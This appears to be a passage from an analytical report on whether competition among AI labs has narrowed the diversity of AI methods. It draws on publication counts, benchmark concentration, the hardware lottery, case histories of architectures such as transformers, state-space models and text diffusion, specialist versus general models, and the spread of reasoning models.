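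More recent counts show a similar pattern within language research. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) covers five venues from 2017 to 2025. At one of them, papers on large language models rose from very few before 2022 to about 445 in 2025. Machine translation, once the leading topic there, peaked around 2019 and then flattened. The number of papers on narrower tasks, such as picking out names in a text, stayed low and stable. New sub-topics multiplied around language models, including systems that look up documents before answering. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) also shows flat or declining work on machine translation between 2020 and 2025.

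Newer counts for the field as a whole conflict. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) divides AI research into 150 topics and measures inequality between them with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all topics are equally common and approaches 1 when one topic accounts for almost all the research. Inequality fell until around 2012 and then rose. In Klinger and colleagues' data, by contrast, topics were becoming more evenly spread in the years just after 2012. Both studies measure balance, so they probably disagree because they include different papers or divide them into topics more or less finely.

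*Paper Espresso* (2026) concludes the opposite, that AI research is "broadening, not converging". Its evidence is that up to 408 new topics appear in a month while the Shannon entropy of topics stays at about 7.9 bits, equivalent to roughly 240 equally common topics. Stable entropy is good evidence against convergence on a few topics, but it doesn't show broadening.

In the same analysis, topic counts miss a change in how diffusion models are built. These models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Papers about them have shifted from an older network design, the U-Net, to the transformer, which language models already use. Because "diffusion models" remains one topic throughout, the entropy barely reflects this convergence.

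Measures based on wording can also be skewed by changes in format. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the vocabulary of papers within each discipline. Physics and mathematics stayed as varied after 2022 as before, while computer science was converging on areas such as deep learning and generative AI. Health and life sciences also seemed to become much more uniform, but most of that effect disappeared once the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, because the papers had grown alike in format more than in subject.

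### Industry's share and influence

If commercial competition narrows research, company research should be narrower than university research. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly compared samples of 1,000 papers with a company author and 1,000 without, all from after 2015. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, recommendation systems and the hardware behind deep learning. Universities did relatively more on health, ethics and some older techniques, such as algorithms modelled on swarms.

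The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. The researchers compared 188 companies, universities and other institutions, controlling for the year and the number of papers each published. Of their 18 estimates of the difference between companies and the rest, 15 suggest that companies are narrower. Only five are large enough relative to their uncertainty to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, although the published table puts significance stars on all 18.

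Some elite American universities, including MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, also looked about as narrow as Google and Microsoft, though the uncertainty around each institution's score is wide. These universities are also among the companies' most frequent collaborators, and about 60% of company papers have a university co-author. If the ranking is right, the important difference may therefore be between institutions with close ties to industry and those without.

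Industry's share of AI research depends on what one counts. Companies accounted for about 10% of institutional participations in AI papers, ten times their share in other fields on arXiv. The 15 most active companies took part in nearly 60% of AI papers in the mid-2000s, when very few such papers existed, then in about 25% between 2015 and 2019, and almost 20% in early 2020. Their share shrank because everyone else's output had grown faster, even though their own hadn't fallen.

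Industry looks much stronger in measures of influence. Papers with a company author received 26.5 citations on average, against 13.6 for the rest. After the researchers controlled for year, topics and number of institutions, company papers still received about twice as many. Koch and Peterson report that Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), found that industry researchers consistently produced the top benchmark results. Koch and Peterson also report that in 2022 the US government put more than $6 billion into AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion.

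Citations can't show that companies steer other researchers towards a method. Researchers may cite company papers because the methods in them work, because the code is available and usable, or because the papers come from a well-known company such as Google. Klinger and colleagues say the idea that companies narrow the field by influencing other researchers is speculative and needs testing.

### How leaderboards select methods

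A benchmark is a shared test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four components: a problem to solve, data split into a training set and an evaluation set, a scoring method, and a public leaderboard. DARPA, the US military's research agency, made such tests standard after the AI programs of the 1980s disappointed their backers. Until then, it had given elite groups large grants with few conditions and had no reliable way to tell which ideas were working.

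Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people from across the field's history and argue that this change prepared the way for an "epistemic monoculture", a research community devoted to one approach and one measure of success. If researchers need a record score to publish well, their safest plan is to slightly improve the current record holder. A new approach usually scores worse at first, so its inventor loses several years of publications. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of the argument, adds a feedback loop. Because deep networks are hard to explain, reviewers can't easily judge them by theory and depend even more on scores.

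Ranking by accuracy also leaves out cost. One hypothetical program for reading X-rays is right 92% of the time. Another is right 91% of the time, costs a hundredth as much to run, and shows which features led to its answer. The first would top the leaderboard, although many hospitals would be better off with the second. A locally efficient method can therefore lose to a rival that is no more versatile. Deep learning's breakthrough came on a test of one task, classifying photographs, where it beat methods that specialists had developed for that purpose.

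Benchmarks can also help an unpopular method gain acceptance. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls the stigma around deep learning and says it took striking results on a widely understood test to change minds. Public leaderboards therefore offer little to a neglected method that needs ten more years of development before it can produce such results.

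Some qualities are hard to score. In a 2023 interview with the science writer Bennie Mols, the philosopher David Danks pointed out that what counts as safe driving depends on the weather, social norms and unexpected events. He thinks deep learning does well where people can define and measure success, and worries that it crowds out research on other problems.

The best data on benchmark use come from *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021). It analysed 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, as catalogued by Papers With Code, and calculated a Gini coefficient for how unevenly the papers on each task used the available datasets. By 2020 the median was 0.60. A task would have that score if 100 uses were divided among four datasets as 85, 5, 5 and 5. After controls for the size and age of each task, the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015.

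In half of the task communities, at least 57.8% of papers used datasets built for a different task. Only 7.5% of papers on image generation used data made for that purpose. This borrowing may favour versatile methods, since a researcher whose method already runs on a popular dataset can apply it to a new task with little change. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all dataset use, so a small group had great influence over what counted as progress.

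Dataset concentration rose more slowly in language research than in the rest of the field, and whether it rose there at all depended on the statistical model. That weakens any claim that dataset concentration produced today's paradigm, because large language models came from the part of the field where concentration was least evident. Researchers can also apply any compatible method to a shared dataset. Koch and colleagues also give benign reasons for sharing. Good datasets are expensive, and researchers need a common test to compare results.

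Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that leaderboards give developers a strong incentive to build the next top model and much less reason to build teams of models that approach problems differently. Nearly all prominent leaderboards rank single models, and a company that reaches the top gains publicity, investment and recruits. Singer and Garzino Demo see the same risk that Zollman modelled, that a community will settle too early on the wrong answer. Their example is the stomach ulcer, where one influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria as a cause. Research on a bacterial cause nearly stopped, but a few dissenters continued and proved to be right.

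This argument is based on incentives and formal models, without data on how developers responded to leaderboards. A company could also enter a team of models in most tests as a single system. The teams that Singer and Garzino Demo recommend could consist entirely of transformers, so following their advice might not increase paradigm diversity.

### Why the counts don't identify a cause

Competition, merit and shared hardware could each have produced the surge after 2012. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) dates the change to AlexNet, a neural network that won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Koch and Peterson report that its error rate was more than 10% below any competitor's, which suggests it won on merit, but also that its design was nearly identical to that of a 1989 network. The older network had about 10,000 adjustable numbers, and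 graphics chips developed for video games allowed AlexNet to have 60 million. Other kinds of methods couldn't use those chips or the contest's 1.3 million photographs nearly as well.

Competition then gave companies a reason to continue in the same direction. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power guarantees some improvement, whereas intellectual breakthroughs are unpredictable. All three causes probably contributed, but publication counts can't measure how much each one did.

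Competition between AI labs can't fully explain the spread of deep learning, which has also grown in other sciences. *From inference to prediction* (2026) finds that since 2015, deep learning has grown faster than total scientific output in all four broad domains it covers, while linear and logistic regression have stagnated or lost ground. Most of the scientists who adopted deep learning weren't competing with OpenAI or Google. They may have found it more accurate, or adopted it because the software was free and journal editors liked it. Logistic regression remains well established in medicine, where researchers validate results by different standards, so what a field accepts as proof can keep an older method in use.

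Publication counts also miss much of what happens in the labs. Koch and Peterson report that after GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI stopped releasing full papers and code for its models as it began to sell them. The counts would look the same whether a closed lab was testing radical alternatives or ignoring them. A paper on a student's weekend experiment also counts as much as one on a $100 million training run. Publication counts therefore measure researchers' attention better than the allocation of money and chips, which competition between frontier labs affects most directly.

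### Studies that could separate the causes

One way to isolate competition is to compare parts of the field that companies entered with parts they left alone. With invented figures for the effective number of methods in use, the calculation would be:

```
                          before   after   change
companies entered           10       6       -4
no companies entered        10       8       -2
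extra loss with companies                    -2
```

Better methods and cheaper chips would affect both groups, so only the extra loss of two would count as evidence against competition. The comparison fails if companies entered where deep learning was already winning, which they probably did. Researchers would need cases where a company arrived for an unrelated reason, such as a tax break that led it to open a laboratory near one university instead of another. Klinger and colleagues suggest following individual researchers who move from universities into industry. That would work best with a comparison group of people who received similar offers but stayed at their universities.

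Testing which method is better requires experiments that give rival methods the same money, data and engineering effort. One contest wouldn't be enough. *Position* (2026) summarises evidence that the winner often depends more on the choice of test set than on the method, and that random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported gains. The experimenters would have to choose many tests in advance and repeat each run. They would also have to vary the budget, because neural networks were out of favour in the early 2000s and might well have lost a fair contest at the scale researchers could then afford.

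The same experiments could separate a method's merit from the effects of hardware if the experimenters recorded both the number of arithmetic operations and the price. If a method matches the transformer's results with the same number of operations but costs five times as much, the chips are probably unsuitable for it or its software is immature. Better chips alone are unlikely to make a method competitive if it needs five times as many operations.

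To learn about the frontier labs, outsiders would need records that the companies don't publish. The most useful would be the share of computing power given to each method and a list of abandoned projects, showing each project's results at the time and why it was stopped. A project dropped after a poor result at a fair scale would support the explanation that methods are dropped on merit. If managers had stopped promising work to meet a rival's release date, that would be direct evidence that competition eliminates methods.

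## Histories of methods that lost ground or survived

Case histories can supply some of what publication counts leave out, including who dropped a method, what replaced it and what the abandoned method did well. The best-documented cases concern network architectures, specialised systems that competed with general models on specialised tasks, and the reasoning models that spread after 2024.

### How the transformer displaced recurrent networks

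Before 2017, most neural networks for language were recurrent. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and updates a summary, called the hidden state, after each token. The summary after token 500 depends on the summary after token 499, so a chip has to compute them in order.

A transformer breaks this chain during training because each position draws directly on the earlier tokens, and the whole training text is available from the start. The chip can therefore process every position at once, and graphics chips do this kind of parallel arithmetic very well. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, call parallel training part of the computational foundation of modern language models.

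The transformer pays for this with many more comparisons between tokens. In each layer, the work grows roughly as follows:

| Length of text | Sequential steps in a recurrent network | Pairs of tokens a transformer compares |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1,000 | about 500,000 |
| 100,000 tokens | 100,000 | about 5 billion |

For a text 100 times as long, a recurrent network needs 100 times as many steps, while a transformer needs 10,000 times as many comparisons between tokens. When generating text, a transformer must also store data about every earlier token, whereas a recurrent network keeps a summary of fixed size. The recurrent network therefore needed less computation and memory on long texts. It lost to the transformer because it was slow to train and because its summary loses details that a transformer can look up exactly.

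Researchers chose the transformer over recurrent networks before the frontier labs were selling chatbots. Google's team designed it to translate between languages, and OpenAI used it for the first GPT model in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. Commercial rivalry over chatbots therefore can't have eliminated recurrent networks, though rivalry for the best translation scores may have contributed to their decline.

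### The hardware lottery

The transformer's success depended on the chips researchers happened to have, so it may be a case of the hardware lottery. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) introduced the term and applied it to software as well as chips.

Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors of the time passed data to memory through a single channel and were very slow at multiplying large matrices, the main operation in a neural network. Engineers built special machines for AI, but most of those that went into use were designed mainly for LISP and Prolog, programming languages suited to hand-written logical rules.

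Graphics chips, which also made AlexNet possible, eventually solved the problem by accident. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

The transformer is a less clear case of luck, because its designers knew which chips they had and wanted a network that could train in parallel on them, which is ordinary engineering. As with lock-in, the claim is hard to prove, because nobody knows how recurrent networks would have done on hardware built for them, a difficulty Hooker acknowledges.

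Hooker's argument is stronger for methods that arrived later. She estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and a chip pays off only if it stays in use for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore design for methods that already have customers. This may have held back the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to help image classifiers recognise rotated objects. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, but its performance dropped sharply on chips optimised for matrix multiplication.

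Research can also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for chips that aren't yet widely available, which would help create a market for them. This is realistic for a university group with several years to spare, but much less so for a lab that must release a competitive model within months.

### State-space models and linear attention

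Linear attention and state-space models fix the recurrent network's worst defect, because chips can train them in parallel. Like a recurrent network, both compress the preceding text into a summary of fixed size, which saves memory on long texts. Linear attention stores associations between pieces of information, while state-space models update their summary with equations adapted from the study of dynamical systems.

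However, the old weakness remains. As Tan and colleagues explain, a model that keeps only a compressed summary can't retrieve individual past tokens. The summary may record that a contract contained a serial number but not the number itself.

The Chinese lab MiniMax combined linear attention with full attention in its earlier models, but returned to full attention throughout for M2, released in October 2025. MiniMax (2025) explained that more efficient methods could not yet reliably beat full attention in an industrial system. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, reports that the company also tested layers in which each token attends only to nearby tokens, then kept full attention in all 62 layers. According to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*, the more efficient variants had trouble connecting clues from distant parts of a document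 at larger scale.

M3, which followed in June 2026, uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. Sparse attention keeps every token but consults only some of them each time, so MiniMax could still save computing power while keeping the tokens retrievable. A single company compared the alternatives at scale and rejected one for a stated technical reason. This is about as close to a fair comparison as public evidence gets, although the account comes from the company itself.

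Most other developers have settled on mixtures. Tan and colleagues examined 58 publicly documented model releases and counted as hybrids those that combine different attention or memory mechanisms:

| Period | Releases | Hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 6 | 0 |
| 2024–2025 | 25 | 9 (36%) |
| 2026, to 22 September | 27 | 17 (63%) |

Their definition is broad enough to include models that alternate between nearby and long-range attention, which have no recurrent component. Their list of eleven leading open-weight models is more informative. Five contain layers with a recurrent summary, usually three for every layer of ordinary or sparse attention. If all layers are the same size, a 3:1 mixture cuts the memory that grows with the text by about three quarters. All eleven models keep some way to retrieve individual tokens. Three of the five with recurrent layers are Qwen models from Alibaba,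 where Tan and colleagues work. The list omits closed models because their makers don't disclose the architecture.

Recurrence lost as a complete architecture but survived as a component. Almost half of the leading open models use it, but there are no pure state-space models near the frontier, so counting only those would suggest that the idea had died out. These hybrids add less to paradigm diversity than the number of designs suggests, because a hybrid can still have the same pretraining, data and rewards as any other model.

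### Text diffusion

Text diffusion models depart further from the dominant paradigm, because they don't write one token after another. In the simplest version, training hides a random share of the tokens in a text, and the model learns to fill them in. To write, the model starts with a row of blanks, fills in the tokens it is most confident about, and repeats until no blanks remain. Some versions can also go back and correct an earlier choice, which an ordinary model can't do. Most text diffusion models still use a transformer to make the predictions, so they differ from ordinary models more in training objective than in architecture.

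Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, date the turning point to 2024, when diffusion models began to match ordinary ones in quality at small scale. Their main attraction is speed. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes an experimental model that works on 256 tokens at a time and needs about 12 passes for each block. With a single user on one graphics chip, its speed is:

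```
tokens produced per pass     19.74
time per pass                0.01356 seconds

speed = 19.74 / 0.01356 ≈ 1,456 tokens per second
```

Gemma 4, the ordinary model from which Google made DiffusionGemma, produces 204 tokens per second on the same chip. It reaches 303 with a shortcut that drafts several tokens ahead for the main model to check. The diffusion version is therefore about five times as fast as the best ordinary setup, but it is less accurate:

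| Test | DiffusionGemma | DiffusionGemma writing left to right | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, competition mathematics | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, advanced science | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |

The middle column shows that the same weights score 15 points higher on competition mathematics when they produce one token at a time, so most of the gap comes from writing many tokens at once. When the model chooses several tokens in the same pass, it can't base any of them on the others. Kuleshov and colleagues describe a model that writes "she sell" because it chose one word to fit "she sells" and the other to fit "they sell". On easy problems the difference in scores almost disappears.

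The speed advantage also depends on how many people use the chip. When it serves one person, an ordinary model spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, leaving much of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Diffusion uses that capacity. When many people send requests at once, the operator can use it for ordinary models too, by processing the requests together. Google DeepMind found that ordinary models produce more in total from around 32 simultaneous requests, though it hadn't yet optimised DiffusionGemma for this. Kim, Hooper and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, also found that ordinary models produce more in total when serving requests in batches. A company with millions of users therefore has less to gain from diffusion than a hospital running a model on its own machine, even if both use identical chips.

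The computing power needed for training is another obstacle. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier estimates that a diffusion model needs 16 to 23 times as much computing power as an ordinary model to predict text equally well, depending on the type of diffusion. They say they have substantially reduced the 16-fold figure. They also cite a study in which masked diffusion eventually overtook ordinary training when developers had limited text and had to reuse it many times. This advantage could matter a great deal if labs run short of new text.

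Google avoided most of this cost by converting Gemma 4 with less than 10% of the tokens used to train the original. NVIDIA also starts its diffusion models from ordinary ones. Conversion makes diffusion models affordable, but it makes them depend on the method they might replace, and they can inherit any falsehood or bias that the original model learned from its data.

The company Inception sells Mercury 2, a diffusion model. In Google DeepMind's tests, it scored 91.7 on AIME 2026, above Gemma 4, but did worse on the science test. Mercury 2's size isn't public, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better, but it does show that diffusion models can do well at mathematics.

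Researchers also disagree about whether current chips favour diffusion. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware optimised for transformers could lead the industry to neglect text diffusion even if it would be better in the long run. Kuleshov and colleagues instead think diffusion could win the hardware lottery when models are in use, because it keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, as the transformer did in training. The DiffusionGemma results support this view for small numbers of users but count against it for large numbers.

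Diffusion is more firmly established in biology. There is no natural reason to write a protein sequence from left to right, and scientists often want a sequence with a particular property, which is easier to get from a model that can revise the whole sequence. The protein model ESM3 uses masked diffusion and has up to 100 billion parameters. In language, nobody has publicly scaled diffusion to the size, data and computing power of a frontier model, so there is no public evidence that it does worse than other methods at that scale.

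### When general models beat specialists

Contests between specialised systems and general models are the most direct test of the claim that versatile methods displace locally efficient ones. Three are especially well known:

| Contest | Specialised system | General model |
|---|---|---|
| ConvFinQA, questions about company finances | BloombergGPT: 43% | GPT-4: 69–76% |
| MedQA, questions in the style of US medical licensing exams | Med-PaLM 2: 86.5% | GPT-4 with elaborate prompts: 90.2% |
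| International Mathematical Olympiad | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, in 2024: 28 of 42 points | Gemini Deep Think, in 2025: 35 of 42 points |

Bloomberg, the financial data company, built a language model to test whether training on high-quality financial text would improve results on financial tasks. *BloombergGPT* (2023) reports that the model had 50.6 billion parameters and was trained on 569 billion tokens. Early results, reproduced in *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), suggested that this training helped. BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 on public financial tasks, while three open general models scored between 51.9 and 54.4. Its lead was much larger on Bloomberg's own tests of whether news was positive or negative, where it scored 62.5 and the best of the others scored 35.8. At finding names in financial documents, however, a general model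 with more than three times as many parameters scored about two points higher.

GPT-4 came out in the same month as Bloomberg's paper and outscored Bloomberg's specialist model on ConvFinQA, a financial task, without seeing any worked examples. The ConvFinQA scores in the table come from *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025), which also reports that people without financial training scored 47%.

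BloombergGPT and GPT-4 did not have equal budgets. *FinGPT* (2023) estimates that BloombergGPT cost $2.67 million to train, while OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. Bloomberg also kept its internal tests private, so outsiders couldn't see how GPT-4 would do on the tasks where BloombergGPT had its greatest lead. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) notes that earlier studies had found that general models did better than specially tuned ones on some tasks and worse on others.

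In medicine, the general model needed elaborate prompting to beat a specialized one. Nori and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, gave GPT-4 medical exam questions along with similar solved ones. They had it reason in writing and answer each question several times with the options in a different order, then used its most common answer. GPT-4 made 27% fewer errors this way than Med-PaLM 2, a Google model with additional medical training. The two systems started from different base models, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of that training. The researchers worked at Microsoft, the main investor in OpenAI, which developed GPT-4. Exam scores are also a poor measure of how well a model would treat patients.

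Specialist models have a better record in medical imaging. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that they often did better than general models on the type of image they had trained on, but that general models given modest additional training frequently matched or beat specialist models used without further training. A hospital with labelled images and staff who can retrain a model may therefore have little reason to buy a specialist model, while a clinic without these resources may still be better off with one.

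More than the type of system changed between Google DeepMind's 2024 and 2025 results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems. Google DeepMind (2025) says that experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and Notebookcheck's *Google DeepMind's Gemini earns gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) reports that some solutions took several days. In 2025, Gemini Deep Think solved five problems in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. The problems were also different, and Google had made another year of progress.

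Google DeepMind had also prepared the general model for the event by giving it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some advice on olympiad questions. Both 2024 systems already contained language models, so the contest was not purely between specialists and a generalist. AlphaProof still had an advantage, because a computer can check every step of its formal proofs, while human graders had to read Gemini's.

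None of these contests gave both sides the same budget, so they can't show that versatility itself makes a system better at a given task. They do suggest that versatility can help indirectly. A developer that can sell one model for finance, medicine, programming and other uses can afford a far larger model than a developer that sells only to banks, and the larger model may then beat the specialized one at finance. This advantage goes beyond the earlier cost example, where the general method won only on price.

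BloombergGPT and Med-PaLM 2 were transformers that learned to predict text, and they differed from general models mainly in their data, so their defeat did not reduce the number of architectures or training objectives. Losing AlphaProof's method would reduce diversity more, because its feedback came from a proof checker that accepts only valid steps.

### Why AlphaFold lasted

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. In 2020, its second version easily won CASP, a contest to predict newly determined structures that the organisers withhold from entrants. The AlphaFold database now offers predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Chatbots have improved enormously since 2020 but have not replaced it.

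The form of the problem explains much of the difference. BloombergGPT took in and produced text, which general models handle in vast quantities. AlphaFold predicts positions in space. It learned from structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, and AlphaFold 2 also compares the sequences of related proteins. If two parts of a protein that are far apart in the sequence tend to change together across species, they probably touch when the protein folds. Web text contains little of this information in a form that a general model could learn from.

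AlphaFold's users also have a strong reason to care about accuracy. A slightly wrong protein shape can mislead a team looking for a drug, and the team can check predictions against laboratory measurements. The cost argument in Section 2 implied that specialized models should last in this kind of work. A general model doesn't need to replace AlphaFold, since it can run AlphaFold as a tool and explain the result, which increases demand for AlphaFold.

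AlphaFold has drawn on the dominant paradigm. Its second version relies heavily on attention, and its third uses diffusion to place atoms. ESM3 shows that methods from language modelling can work directly on protein data, so a more general biological model might one day replace AlphaFold. For now, AlphaFold is a counterexample to the claim that general methods always win, but it is weak evidence about specialized methods in fields where most of the work is reading and writing.

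### Drexler's forecast of many services

In 2019, it seemed plausible that AI would develop into many specialized systems like AlphaFold. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Drexler (2019) argued against treating advanced AI as a single mind pursuing its own goals. He focused on how people produce AI systems and what services those systems perform. He called his model Comprehensive AI Services and expected automation to proceed in small steps, though it might eventually cover every human task.

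*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years later, criticises the report for neglecting foundation models. Its author had understood Drexler to predict that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy, but acknowledges that Drexler may not have meant this. If he did, the prediction has been mostly wrong for text, where developers now usually start from one large model and adapt it, often with only a written instruction.

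Drexler returned to the subject in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, where he describes general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services and applies the idea to language models. That version has held up better because companies sell access to models as a service, and developers combine models with search engines, calculators and specialised programs.

The forecast was mainly about how people would organise AI, and it was more accurate about that than about training methods. Many services can run on the same model without adding to the diversity of training paradigms.

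### How reasoning models spread

In the histories so far, competition mostly removed methods or turned them into components. The history of reasoning models begins with competition producing a new one. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which had learned through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition on a single attempt, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. Rivals followed quickly:

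| Lab | First public reasoning model | Days after o1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview, 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi k1.5, 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| xAI | Grok 3, 17 February 2025 | 158 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | 165 |

OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users and didn't publish the training method. The full version of DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, came with its weights and a paper describing how the company had trained it, so any lab with a good base model could follow the method. In one experiment, DeepSeek took a pretrained model and rewarded it for correct answers in the required format, without first showing it human examples of reasoning. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from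 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek also described two more complicated approaches that it had failed to make work, which gave other labs less reason to try them.

Imitation probably doesn't explain every entry in the table. Researchers had already been studying how to use more computing power when a model answers, and Moonshot released its model on the same day as the full DeepSeek-R1, too early to have copied it. Some labs may have been close to the same discovery when o1 appeared, but its release still showed them that the approach worked, which is valuable to know when deciding where to spend a large budget.

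This history fits poorly with the exploration dilemma in section 2, in which labs leave new methods to others because discoveries leak. OpenAI's discovery leaked within months, yet OpenAI had thought it worth pursuing. A few months' lead may have been enough to justify the work. The experiment was also less risky than a new architecture, because OpenAI could add the new training stage to models it already had. The dilemma should be more severe for a method that requires restarting from pretraining.

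Labs adopted written reasoning before answering largely because of its scores in mathematics and programming. The models it displaced, which answered straight away, were cheaper and often just as good. DiffusionGemma, which can work either way, used an average of 4,001 tokens across seven tests with reasoning and 829 without. Reasoning raised its score on competition mathematics from 50.8 to 69.1, but on school mathematics only from 95.8 to 96.3. On a test that combines images and text, reasoning lowered the score from 66.0 to 54.3. Many developers now keep the older way of answering available by letting users switch reasoning on or off.

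The new method first increased diversity and then reduced it. Counting the six labs in the table equally, and treating the use of reasoning training as the only difference between them, the effective number of methods was:

```
September 2024:   1 of 6 labs     1.57
December 2024:    3 of 6 labs     2.00
February 2025:    6 of 6 labs     1.00
```

In December 2024, the labs were evenly divided between two methods because they were halfway through switching from one to the other. Diversity lasts only if some labs keep a different method after seeing the new one succeed.

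Reinforcement learning has since spread to models that generate text in other ways. Kuleshov and colleagues describe versions for diffusion models, and Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train DiffusionGemma. The feedback used to train these models has become more like that used for competing models, though they still generate text differently.

### The bias in choosing cases

A single history can disprove a universal claim. AlphaFold shows that general models don't replace every specialised system, and GPT-4's result on ConvFinQA shows that a specialised system doesn't always win on its own subject. Finding out how often specialised systems lose would require data on all of them, including those nobody wrote about.

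BloombergGPT is well known partly because a famous company spent millions of dollars on it and a general model beat it almost at once, and AlphaFold because it transformed a scientific field. Nobody writes the history of a factory's fault detector that has worked adequately since 2018, or of a legal model that closed after six months without publishing a score. Ordinary methods that survived may outnumber the famous ones that lost ground, but we can't estimate the proportion from cases chosen for their drama. Tan and colleagues' inventory of architectures is larger, but they also chose its entries by judgement and had to rely on what developers disclosed.

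Whether a method seems to have failed also depends on when its history ends. In 2023, text diffusion looked like a failure, and leading models rarely used linear attention. By late 2026, companies were selling text diffusion models, and recurrent layers were common in open models. A method with few users today may still spread if training becomes cheaper or different chips become available.

A fairer study would choose its models before knowing how they fared. Researchers could take every specialised model published in 2023, record its main task and cost, and check after three years which still had paying users, which had become components of larger systems, and which had been discontinued. They would also need to ask former users why they left. A bank that switched because GPT-4 was more accurate would support a different explanation from one that already paid for GPT-4 and switched to cancel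 its other contract.

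## What researchers say and where investors put their money

Frontier labs keep their reasons for choosing one method over another private, so case histories and publication counts rarely show them. People who have worked inside the labs can describe how managers make these choices. But several of the researchers who complain most publicly that the labs are too alike now run companies that promise an alternative, so they have a commercial reason to say the labs have overlooked something.

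### Why former insiders think the labs converged

Jerry Tworek worked at OpenAI for nearly seven years, led the development of o1, and left in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he told the podcast Core Memory that all the major labs were optimising the same transformer technology and that most users couldn't tell the best models apart. He blamed this similarity partly on fierce competition, because a lab that falls behind may lose users and struggle to justify what it spends on chips. He also blamed very high pay, which makes researchers unwilling to risk their jobs on a long shot, and rigid organisation charts, which discourage work across teams. Rigid organisation charts could have the same effect at a lab with no competitors.

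In another podcast interview that month, Tworek compared AI models to airliners, which look alike because of strong economic forces. He argued that AI customers can switch supplier at any time, so every lab needs the best model at the lowest price, and a lab that tries something fundamentally different risks losing market share. Tworek, a former research executive, was describing the exploration dilemma from section 2. The fullest account of the interview, Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), is a summary, so it is a poor source for his exact words. The episode description on the podcast site Brapodd also reports that he attributed convergence to economic forces.

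The airliner comparison doesn't show whether anything good has been lost. Airliners may look alike because a tube with wings is the cheapest way to carry passengers, or because of lock-in, since airports, factories and pilot training all suit that shape. Tworek accepts that nobody can know the value of untried methods.

He also described how OpenAI explored by committing to reasoning models when they had no obvious market. In his account, o1 was good at puzzles but not practical, and only o3, a later model that could use tools, met a real demand. He thinks OpenAI's early lead in pretraining and reinforcement learning brought compounding advantages, which is a reason for a competitive lab to take such risks.

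Tworek is unsure whether competition will keep favouring versatile methods. If progress comes mainly from better data, he expects labs to specialise, because resources used to train one skill aren't available for another. If it comes from research breakthroughs, a single discovery could improve a model in every field and remove the advantage of companies that specialise in one.

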